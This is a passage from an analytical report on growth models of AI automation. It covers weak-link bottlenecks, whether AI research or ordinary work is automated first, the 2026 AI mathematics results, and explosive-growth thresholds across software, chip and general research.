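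A different way of dividing up past growth gives Erdil and Barnett more support. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones, whose idea equation underlies the software feedback loop, and Christopher Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. They find that TFP growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower, because improving existing machines, such as looms and lathes, would have helped less and less while people still did all the other tasks.

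However, the 87% doesn't separate automation from research, because someone had to invent the machines that took over each new task. It also depends on ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, removing nearly all of the benefit they attribute to automation.

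### Machines that build machines

A bakery with ten ovens and one baker gains little from an eleventh oven. Capital and labour are complements in most of today's economy, so adding equipment soon stops helping unless workers also become more productive. But if machines could do all the work of the baker and of the people who mine the metal, build the ovens and repair them, adding machines would increase the output of everything, including more machines.

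Trammell and Korinek write the simplest version as

$$Y = AK + BL$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ is human labour and $B$ is the productivity of that labour. $A$ is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Once machines produce nearly all output, their number grows at the rate

$$g_K = sA - d$$

where $s$ is the share of output that people invest and $d$ is the share of machines that wear out each year.

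Suppose people invest 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year and each machine can build one more in a year. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year and doubles about every five years, without any new inventions. If engineers make machines twice as productive, growth rises to 35% and the doubling time falls to about two years. Human workers keep producing as much as before, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

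Natural resources would slow this process but not stop it. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5%. In their model, the steady growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income going to inputs that people can't accumulate. Today those inputs are mostly labour and their share is about 67%, so 1% technological progress a year supports 1.5% growth. If machines could replace labour and only natural resources remained scarce, that share would be 5% and the same progress would support 20% growth.

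#### Automating research alone

Now suppose AI does all research while people still do all production. Computers and laboratory equipment take the place of researchers, and their quantity grows with output, so the growth rate of technology is

$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

In this equation, $A$ is the level of technology in the whole economy. Growth accelerates by itself only if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, the same condition as for AI software, but Bloom and colleagues estimate the economy-wide ratio at only about a third. At that ratio, with the population growing 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run growth from about 0.33% to 0.5%.

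The two cases differ because research has diminishing returns. Discoveries usually get harder to make, whereas a second machine can build as many machines as the first did. Trammell and Korinek's review covers several other models, and the effect of automating research varies much more across them than the effect of automating ordinary work does.

| What AI automates | Assumption | Effect on long-run growth |
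|---|---|---|
| Production | Machines can replace labour, and resources don't limit output | The growth rate keeps rising |
| Production | Natural resources are scarce | Growth is much higher but steady |
| Research | Ideas get harder to find quickly | Growth is higher but steady |
| Research | Ideas get harder to find slowly | Growth accelerates without limit |
| Research | Many experiments must wait for earlier results | Growth is higher but steady |
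| Research | Each invention soon makes the last one obsolete | Growth may rise or fall |

The last row needs explanation. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention before something better replaces it. If automated research produced replacements within weeks, companies would have little reason to pay for research, however cheap.

Some estimates are much more favourable to research. Expanding the research workforce usually means hiring less talented people, but a company can run as many copies of its best AI as its chips allow. Without the decline in average talent, one estimate of the ratio rises to about 0.6. In semiconductors, efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce, which implies a ratio of 5 if discoveries outside the industry contributed nothing. As the previous section showed, estimates for AI software fall on both sides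 of 1.

Automated research could also bring a large temporary boost. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, according to Trammell and Korinek. The supply of chips has been doubling every ten months. Trammell and Korinek point out that a temporary burst of discovery could have permanent effects if it produced the machines that automate everything else. On that path, automating production still causes most of the growth, but automating research comes first and is therefore the earlier indicator.

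#### Office work does not close the loop

The growth in Trammell and Korinek's strong result requires machines that can replace people throughout production. Software that settles insurance claims makes insurance cheaper, but it can't pour concrete for a data centre or repair a power line. AI could take over most office work and still leave people doing the physical jobs that limit how fast more machines can be built. Scores on office tasks are therefore poor evidence that this kind of growth is near.

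Conversely, Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines replace people only in making more machines, while people still provide most consumer services. Growth could then take off while shops, schools and salons looked much the same as before. Someone watching for such a takeoff would learn more from mines, construction sites and chip factories than from claims departments. As of 2025, an examination of the supply chains for robots and computers had found little evidence of one.

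### Tasks that hold back the whole economy

Few economists doubt that output would grow rapidly if machines could do every task, but they disagree more about what happens when machines can do most of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Although computing became almost free, productivity was still limited by the other things that work requires.

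Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is well below 1, so that a huge surplus of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $s$ of GDP, output rises by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

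The table shows the resulting gain for software, at about 2% of GDP, and for all cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer, at about a third of GDP.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

With the preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by only 18%. The calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves out what former office workers would produce if they moved into nursing or construction. It also leaves out any discoveries the AI would make. Still, it is a useful check on the intuition that unlimited AI office workers would mean unlimited wealth.

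Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation helps to produce new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, yearly growth in income per person rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the tasks.

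The simulations suggest that growth statistics may give little warning of full automation. In the slower scenario, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that will always need people for 3% of tasks look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first and eventually falls to 0.5% a year in the second.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, takes the optimists' side and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones expects. The dispute is partly about whether history is a guide. Past machines each did a narrow range of tasks, and a system that could learn almost any task might remove weak links much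 faster. AI progress in coding and mathematics has certainly outpaced the historical average, but it is much less clear that the same is true of rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night, two of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades.

Erdil and Barnett use the same reasoning against automated research. They note that programming libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated much of what researchers once did, without an explosion of discoveries, which suggests that the remaining tasks held research back. They make a similar argument about experiments and the supply of chips. But if bottlenecks limit what automated research can achieve, they should also limit what AI achieves by automating half of ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett can accept this, because they expect growth to accelerate greatly only after years or decades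 of spreading automation. Still, this limit means replacing labour can drive growth by itself only near the end of that process.

### Which jobs can AI take over first?

People who expect AI to automate science early often assume that a scientist's job is mainly thinking. Erdil and Barnett test this assumption on medical scientists, using 14 tasks from O*NET, an American survey of occupations. For each task, they ask whether someone could do it using abstract reasoning alone, which includes writing reports, writing code and proving theorems.

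They judge that only six of the 14 tasks qualify. Among the five most important, only one does:

| Importance score | Task | Reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Follow strict safety procedures with toxic materials | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, parasites and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease and its treatment | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse samples of organs, tissue and cells | No |
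| 82 | Standardise drug doses and methods of immunisation | Yes |

The other five tasks that qualify are teaching, writing papers, applying for grants, advising doctors and working with health officials on safety standards. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. Many tasks required either physical presence or complicated work on a computer, such as operating several programs over a long project.

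They conclude that an AI able to do a scientist's whole job could already do a great deal of routine work. It would need to operate ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues, keep a project on course for months and handle equipment. An AI with those skills could also do much of the work of shop assistants, estate agents and IT staff. They therefore expect AI to automate a large share of conventional jobs before it greatly accelerates science.

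Some of the labels are debatable. Planning a study and investigating the cause of a disease are both labeled as needing more than reasoning, although much of that work is reading, thinking and writing. If both moved to the other column, the count would be eight of 14. But AI still couldn't prepare a tissue sample, and Erdil and Barnett's argument requires only a few such tasks.

#### AI researchers are unusual researchers

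The choice of occupation is a bigger problem. A medical scientist is a poor stand-in for an AI researcher, who handles no toxic materials and runs experiments by sending code to a data centre. Critics of the essay give several reasons why AI research could be among the first jobs to be automated, even compared with other jobs that people do entirely on a computer.

AI research often produces results that a computer can score, such as the accuracy of a trained model or the speed of a program, and developers can use those scores to train AI to do the work. Failed attempts also do little harm in research. An AI that proposes nine bad ideas and one excellent one is useful if experiments can tell them apart without much time or compute, whereas a surgeon who failed that often would seriously harm patients.

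Companies also have a financial reason to automate AI research early. The first AI systems that can replace skilled workers may be expensive to run, so companies will want to use them where salaries are highest, and leading AI researchers are paid extremely well. No licensing board can block this, as one might in medicine or law. AI companies also know this job better than any other, because they have years of their own code and experiment records and can ask the people whose work they want to automate.

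*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay, argues that AI companies are deliberately trying to automate AI research because success would help with everything else. On this account, AI research is automated fairly steadily because companies work on it continuously. Teachers and novelists notice little for years, until companies turn to their work with much better tools and automate it more abruptly.

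Erdil and Barnett think companies have a stronger incentive to automate ordinary work, because they expect AI that can browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office tasks to earn more than AI that assists elite scientists. People who agree about the revenue could still disagree about which kind of work will be automated first, since a company might sell office automation mainly to pay for research. The two kinds of work also require many of the same skills. For example, an agent that can use unfamiliar software without getting stuck is useful to both an insurer and a research team.

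AI research is also harder to check than the critics suggest. A small experiment gives a quick score, but it may take months to learn whether an idea works in the largest models. The same 2025 essay concedes that researchers depend on taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and that nobody knows how to train AI to have it. Unlike claims handling, the most important research has no past examples to learn from.

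Even so, Erdil and Barnett's argument concerns full automation, and the software loop could become self-sustaining while people still choose the ideas.

### Mathematics as a test of the order

In 2026 AI went much further in mathematics than almost anyone had predicted. Williams (2026) describes the pace in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. A month later, it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

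Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, had given a 10% chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium Problem by the end of the year.

Ordinary work changed much less. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) concludes that AI is changing work faster than it is changing employment, with no sign of mass technological unemployment in broad measures. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith says that human labour remains valuable, whereas nearly all his acquaintances in San Francisco believe AI's main effect is to displace workers.

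A mathematical proof by AI is more fairly compared with results on the Remote Labor Index than with employment data, because the index also measures capability, while employment data measure effects. A leading model from June 2026 successfully completed only about one in six of the index's freelance projects, even though AI had by then resolved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades.

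Erdil and Barnett's predicted order was therefore wrong for mathematics, where AI greatly accelerated the whole field before it could reliably do routine office work. Their way of sorting tasks was more accurate, since they had listed theorem proving among the tasks that require only abstract reasoning, which they said were the easiest to automate. Their mistake was to generalise from medical scientists to research as a whole.

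The Riemann proof also shows that AI can transform a field without replacing the people in it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though the attempt produced a new result about the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians still choose problems, teach students and explain what proofs mean, so these results did not require automating their whole job.

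#### Why mathematics may be a special case

Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. By the next day, several independent checking programs had confirmed the 17-million-line proof, and no human had to understand it first. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean to establish that they have a theorem before writing it up so that others can follow it. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

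In laboratory science, no program can certify an answer from the text of an argument. A biologist who thinks a compound kills a parasite must make the compound, grow the parasite and wait. Better reasoning could help her pick a better compound and perhaps spare her many useless experiments, but she would still have to test it. The results in mathematics are not evidence about whether AI can prepare tissue samples or run a clinical trial, because nobody was testing those skills. Eight of the 14 tasks on Erdil and Barnett's list remain about as hard to automate as before.

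AI research lies between mathematics and biology. It happens entirely on computers and much of it involves mathematics, so Williams thinks the Riemann proof could be an early sign of faster progress in AI. He also says this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields, in which case models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The mathematical results make early automation of AI research more likely than it seemed in 2025, especially for work such as designing faster algorithms, where a computer can check the answer. They are weaker evidence that AI can choose which expensive experiment to run.

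### What the conclusion needs

Whether Erdil and Barnett are right to put benchmarks of ordinary abilities ahead of benchmarks of research depends on what the benchmarks are for.

Forecasting economic value requires only the claim that ordinary labour is worth far more than research labour. The spending figures establish this, even if research causes much more growth than Erdil and Barnett think. The order in which AI takes over jobs makes no difference here. Investors and finance ministries should therefore follow Erdil and Barnett's advice.

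To warn of explosive growth, benchmarks must track whether machines can replace people throughout production, and an average score on office tasks can be very misleading. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited productivity in a third of the economy raises output by half, while in two thirds it triples output and in nine tenths it raises output tenfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, so a useful set of tests would concentrate on the tasks AI does worst, many of them physical. Ordinary abilities deserve priority for this purpose, but the most important ones are probably not those that companies would find most profitable to automate next.

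The case for putting ordinary work first is not convincing if the goal is the earliest possible warning. It assumes that most other jobs will be automated before AI research and that the software feedback loop is weak. If AI research is automated first and the loop is strong, scores on benchmarks of ordinary work could stay low until quite late and then rise quickly. The events of 2026 weakened the assumption that other jobs come first, and the evidence on the loop, including the compute bottleneck, is too uncertain to make up for that.

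Erdil and Barnett predict that several waves of disruptive automation will reshape labour markets and public opinion before AI causes explosive growth or dramatic medical progress. This prediction could eventually settle part of the question. Those waves had not appeared in broad employment statistics by late 2026, but that is only weak evidence against Erdil and Barnett, because they allow for years or decades. It is also only weak evidence against a takeoff that begins with research, since Trammell and Korinek note that such a takeoff would give very little warning in ordinary economic data.

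None of the three premises concerns power. A country that automated only AI research, chip design, cyber operations and weapons development might add less to its GDP than one that automated bookkeeping and retail, but still gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Governments might therefore direct scarce AI systems to those four fields first, although they would need much more control over AI companies than most have now.

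The weak-link argument itself gives a reason not to choose benchmarks by economic value alone. In Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth accelerates only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, but breaking one link can do enormous damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Software is about 2% of GDP, so that ability would count for almost nothing in a test suite weighted by economic output.

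## What models with both feedback loops say about each kind of automation

The growth models described so far mostly change one kind of automation and hold the other fixed. But AI is likely to take over parts of AI research and parts of ordinary work at the same time, and each would speed up the other. Better algorithms make AI workers cheaper for insurers as well as for AI laboratories, and a growing economy can pay for more chips to run them on. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model. The model yields a simple rule for adding up automation across different kinds of work, so a percentage point of automated AI research can be compared with a percentage point of automated claims handling.

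### Four kinds of work in one network

Final output is everything people consume or invest, from insurance to power stations. Software research improves AI algorithms, chip research increases the computing power that a dollar buys, and general research raises productivity in the rest of the economy. In each of these four areas, AI does some share of the tasks that workers used to do.

The link between them is AI labour, the total amount of work that AI can do. It depends on how much work the software gets out of a unit of compute, how much compute a dollar's worth of chips provides, and how many dollars' worth of chips the economy has. Spending on chips grows in line with output, so the growth rate of AI labour is

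$$g_N = g_S + g_H + g_Y$$

where $g_S$ is the growth rate of software efficiency, $g_H$ that of chip efficiency and $g_Y$ that of output.

If AI does a share $f$ of the tasks in a sector, a 1% rise in AI labour raises the sector's total labour by about $f$%. In research, the value of that extra labour depends on how steeply returns diminish, measured by $d$, the number of times research effort must double for each lasting doubling of the technology. $d$ is the inverse of the return $r$ in the single-loop models. For AI software, $d$ is about 1. For chips it is about 0.2, so 15% more research effort has been enough to double performance. For general research it is about 3.1, so doubling productivity takes more than eight times the effort.

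In final output, labour earns about 60% of income, so $f$% more labour directly raises output by $0.6f$%. Firms invest part of the gain in buildings and equipment, and once this capital has caught up, output has risen by the full $f$%. Investment amplifies the gains from general research in the same way, which is why the labour share appears in the last term of the condition:

$$f_Y + \frac{f_S}{d_S} + \frac{f_H}{d_H} + \frac{f_A}{0.6\,d_A} > 1$$

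The subscripts stand for final output ($Y$), software research ($S$), chip research ($H$) and general research ($A$). If the total is above 1, each 1% increase in AI labour eventually produces a further increase of more than 1%, and growth keeps accelerating, which economists call explosive growth.

With the estimates above, each term is a share of tasks multiplied by a fixed weight:

| Kind of work | Diminishing returns | Weight of one percentage point | Share AI must do to reach the threshold alone |
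|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | none | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.54 | cannot reach it |

### How much automation is enough

If AI does the same share of every kind of work, the weights add up to about 7.5 and the threshold is about 13%. If AI does only software and chip research, the threshold is 17% of each. If AI does only software research, even full automation brings the total to exactly 1, the boundary between fading and accelerating growth.

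These thresholds are surprisingly low, and growth would rise well before the economy reached them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double long-run growth. Automating another five percentage points would make it explosive.

A more realistic path would be uneven. Suppose AI does 60% of software research and 5% of everything else. Software contributes 0.6, chip research 0.25, final output 0.05 and general research about 0.03, for a total of 0.93, just short of the threshold. Any of these changes would close the gap:

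- 7.3 more points of software research
- 7.3 more points of final output
- 1.5 more points of chip research
- 13.6 more points of general research

With software research fully automated and 5% of everything else, the case behind the paper's six-year simulation, the total is 1.33.

Uniform automation of 13% would mislead people on both sides of the debate. Those tracking AI research would see AI doing about an eighth of it, with people firmly in charge, while those tracking ordinary work would see a similar share spread over hundreds of occupations. Neither figure would look alarming, and only the weighted total would show that the economy had reached the threshold.

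### Equal weights, unequal priorities

Evaluators should give software research more attention than final output, even though both have a weight of 1, because AI's share of software research can change much faster. A point of software research is 1% of the work in a small profession whose employers build the AI, while a point of final output is 1% of all paid work in the economy. Suppose that in one year AI takes over 20 more points of software research, 4 more points of chip research and 2 more points of final output. Software research and chip research would each add 0.2 to the total, and final output would add 0.02.

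So an indicator's priority depends on its weight multiplied by how fast it is likely to change. Someone forecasting the next two years should closely watch the automation of software research, even though a percentage point of it has no more weight than a percentage point of bookkeeping automation. Over several decades, automating ordinary work could contribute just as much.

The weights also determine how precisely an evaluator must measure each kind of automation. An error of 5 percentage points in a survey of ordinary work changes the total by 0.05. The same error for chip research changes it by 0.25, which is more than enough to move an apparently safe total into the explosive range.

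The shares in the condition measure how much of the work AI actually does. A task counts once AI does it at a competitive cost, and tasks that take up more of the wage bill count for more. A benchmark score of 60% on research problems therefore doesn't mean that $f_S$ is 0.6. Productivity statistics can't substitute for the shares either. Jones and Tonetti show that when automation proceeds smoothly, firms hand a task to machines when machines and people cost the same. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and the gains arrive later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. To estimate the shares, evaluators need to find out whether people or AI are doing the work.

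### Chip research as a third candidate

Chip research has by far the largest weight, although the debate over early-warning indicators is mostly about AI research and ordinary work. Chip research should have its own measurements of capability, use and effect.

One measure of capability is a new chip-design benchmark on which the best AI agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6% (The Information, *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*). Evidence of use could come from Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, which planned to make a platform with seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Customers' usage records would be a very good source for an evaluator if Synopsys agreed to share them.

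In the most dramatic result so far, a start-up's AI agents designed a new processor architecture called Frostbite. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that runs its instructions in sequence. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose the 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. On the other 15, the figure was 3.83 times, so most of the advantage remained on programs the agents had not tuned for. But the design was tested before manufacture and against a simple core, and it is for a general-purpose processor, not a chip for training AI.

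Most current gains are less spectacular. Tom's Hardware describes AI as useful for specific, often mundane tasks, such as turning an engineer's written description of a chip's power wiring into a formal specification for design software. None of this evidence measures the share of chip research that AI does, which is the number the condition requires.

The weight of 5 is also open to doubt because it comes from decades in which chip makers improved designs, materials and manufacturing together, while AI agents currently help mainly with design. If AI did a fifth of design work and almost none of the research on materials and manufacturing, its share of all chip research would be much lower than a fifth.

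Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also starts with a return of about 5, then lowers it to 3 because people's thinking accounts for only about 60% of what goes into hardware research. Better chips also let companies train more capable models, which might roughly double the return. The paper then lowers it to about 4 because discoveries get harder. With a weight of 3, chip research would still count three times as much per point as software research, but the threshold for chip research alone would rise from 20% to 33%, and the threshold for uniform automation from 13% to 18%.

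#### Forethought's odds for three loops

Forethought estimates the chance that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated the work in each of three feedback loops, if nobody deliberately slowed progress down. The third loop, chip production, also requires robots that can build chip factories.

| Feedback loop | Chance of acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
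| Software | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% |

The combined odds are higher because the returns add up across loops, much as the terms do in the condition above. They aren't close to certainty because the loops share weaknesses. For example, if extra compute stops making AI more intelligent, both chip loops weaken at once.

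Chip production gets better odds than chip technology, despite a much lower estimated return, because its estimate is more reliable. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots takes the return above 1. The return to chip research is an extrapolation, and some experts think current chip technology is approaching physical limits. Forethought calls its estimates rough, and Davidson works there, so the estimates are not an independent check on the network model. They do suggest that chip research would still be worth watching if its weight were considerably lower.

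### What the threshold leaves out

The 13% figure depends on an assumption about bottlenecks. In the basic model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, so a large surplus of AI work on some tasks can always make up for scarce human work on others. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks are probably important in the real economy. With bottlenecks, a growing supply of AI workers makes each additional one less valuable, and growth trails off, an effect they call "endogenous dampening".

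The standard formula for an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ shows how strong the dampening can be. Let $x$ be the amount of work AI gets done on each of its tasks, relative to what people get done on each of theirs. If AI does a share $f$ of the tasks, that share counts as

$$f_{\text{effective}} = \frac{f\,x^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}}{f\,x^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma} + (1-f)}$$

When $x$ is 1, the effective share is $f$. The table shows how the 13% threshold changes after AI has become ten times more productive at its tasks.

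| Elasticity of substitution | What 13% automation now counts as | Share AI must do to count as 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 97% |

At 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, AI must take over nearly every task before growth explodes. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the dampening. In the middle row, AI would have to go from doing 13% of tasks to 60% in the time its productivity rises tenfold. That pace is demanding for construction or nursing, but less so for AI research.

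The share of tasks that AI does is therefore a sufficient measure only if there are no bottlenecks. If there are, an evaluator also needs to know how quickly the share is rising and which tasks AI still can't do. A share that stayed at 13% for five years while AI got cheaper and faster would be reassuring, even though the basic model predicts explosive growth at that level.

Even an evaluator who knew exactly how much work AI was doing could be badly wrong about whether growth would accelerate, because the returns are also uncertain. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, the mixed case above comes to 1.05 and passes the threshold. At 0.4, it comes to 0.57, and the total would stay below the threshold even if AI did all of software research.

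#### Crossing the threshold does not give a date

Davidson and colleagues point out that an economy slightly above the threshold might take many decades to show spectacular growth. Growth is explosive whether the total is 1.01 or 2, but it would soon look explosive only with a total of 2.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also objects to the mathematics. Growth models of this kind treat feedback as continuous, so each improvement immediately starts producing the next. Real loops have a generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go around the loop once. For example, a company has to design a chip, manufacture it, install it and train a model on it before that model can help design a better chip.

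Ord proves that a mathematical singularity requires the time taken by each generation of computers to shrink towards zero quickly enough, no matter how large each improvement is. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of the AI that designs the next. If the first takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. But if every generation takes at least, say, six months, at most eight more fit into the next four years, and a finite number of finite improvements can't reach infinity.

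Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, and Ord considers this the default outcome once growth takes off. So the condition is better understood as a test of whether growth keeps accelerating than as a forecast of infinite output. Generation time also affects the comparison between software and chip research. Software research has a lower weight, but developers can use a new algorithm or tool without waiting for a factory. An evaluator should record how long each loop takes as well as how much of the work AI does.

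### When AI research accelerates and the economy does not

In the network model, better AI software makes every kind of AI worker more productive. Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, drop this assumption by modelling narrow and broad capabilities separately. Only narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, feed back into AI research. If better algorithms greatly improve these narrow capabilities, algorithmic progress accelerates even if broad capabilities barely improve.

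For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, better algorithms must keep helping with ordinary work. The condition is

$$\mathcal{E} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{B,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the total strength of the feedback in algorithmic research, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $\varepsilon_{B,A}$ is the percentage rise in broad capabilities when efficiency rises by 1%. The second term measures how that response changes as algorithms improve. Suppose $\mathcal{E}$ is 1.3, so research is accelerating, but the response of broad capabilities shrinks by 0.5% with every 1% rise in efficiency. The sum is 0.8. AI research would speed up while progress in ordinary work slowed down.

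The response might shrink because ordinary work has fewer tasks that can be scored automatically for training than AI research does, and good data on it may be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate than broad ones. They expect this to bring breakthroughs in mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this pattern, but they don't show that AI research has begun to accelerate.

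The same distinction applies to the network. If better software helped only software research, the threshold for uniform automation would rise only from 13% to about 15%, because most of the weight is on chips. The mixed case would change much more, because its total of 0.93 would split into a software loop at 0.6 and a separate loop at 0.33 for the rest of the economy, both far below 1. So automated AI research helps push the whole economy over the threshold only if the resulting AI is useful outside AI research.

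In a narrow acceleration, employment and GDP could stay flat while one company went through several generations of models in a year, which would mislead anyone who relied on those figures for early warning. It would also mislead an investor who took rising scores on AI research tests as a forecast of economic growth. To detect a narrow acceleration, evaluators need to compare scores on tests of AI research with scores on tests of ordinary work. The acceleration is narrow if research scores rise while scores on ordinary work stall. If scores on ordinary work start to catch up, gains are spreading, perhaps because a narrow system has discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a discovery possible, and it could quickly make the acceleration broad.

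### When revenue closes the loop

Better AI can also improve itself without doing any research, by earning money that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback loop to their model. In the notation of their earlier condition, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$r\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(\varepsilon_{C,T} + \varepsilon_{C,D}\right) + r\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,s > 1$$

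The first term is the software feedback loop, the only term that would remain if AI earned nothing. In the second, a more capable model raises output or revenue ($\varepsilon_{Y,C}$), and the money buys training compute and data, which make the next model more capable ($\varepsilon_{C,T}$ and $\varepsilon_{C,D}$). In the third, the money buys compute for research, and $s$ is the weight of that compute in research effort.

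$Y$ can stand for a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue, and the result depends heavily on which. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over the next three years. If ECI rises by 14 points a year, that is about 0.02% per point. Each additional ECI point has taken about 15% more training compute (an elasticity of 6.5), so the loop from output to training compute contributes only about 0.001 to the total.

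AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling every year, which comes to about 8% per ECI point. Measured by this revenue, the same loop contributes about 0.5, roughly 400 times as much as when it is measured by the output that executives expect. With that contribution, the software loop would need a gain in research effort of only about 7.5% per ECI point instead of 15%, and money spent on research compute would reduce the required gain further. On these figures, the 9% reading from Anthropic's engineers would be enough.

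The 8% figure is probably too high, however, because it attributes all revenue growth to better models, including sales to customers who would have bought last year's model if they had heard of it. Assuming that revenue growth came entirely from better models and paid for all new chips guarantees that the loops will account for much of recent progress. A fairer estimate would compare how revenue changed after large and small improvements in capability, and would also require data on the company's sales spending and prices.

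Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors finance most of the spending at AI companies, so the loop can run for years on more money than revenue provides, then weaken suddenly if investors lose confidence. Money also can't always buy compute. They cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

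The two usual indicators, tests of AI research ability and GDP, would both miss acceleration from this loop. AI companies could grow quickly by serving a few industries, with no visible effect on national output, and spend the proceeds on larger training runs designed entirely by people. To detect this acceleration, evaluators would have to track AI companies' revenue, investment and chip purchases alongside the capability of their models.

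## Measuring the automation of AI research

The growth models need estimates of the share of AI research done by AI and of how much this speeds up the research. No single measurement gives either one. Evaluators have tests of what AI can do, company figures on what it is doing, and a few trials and surveys on whether researchers get more done with AI.

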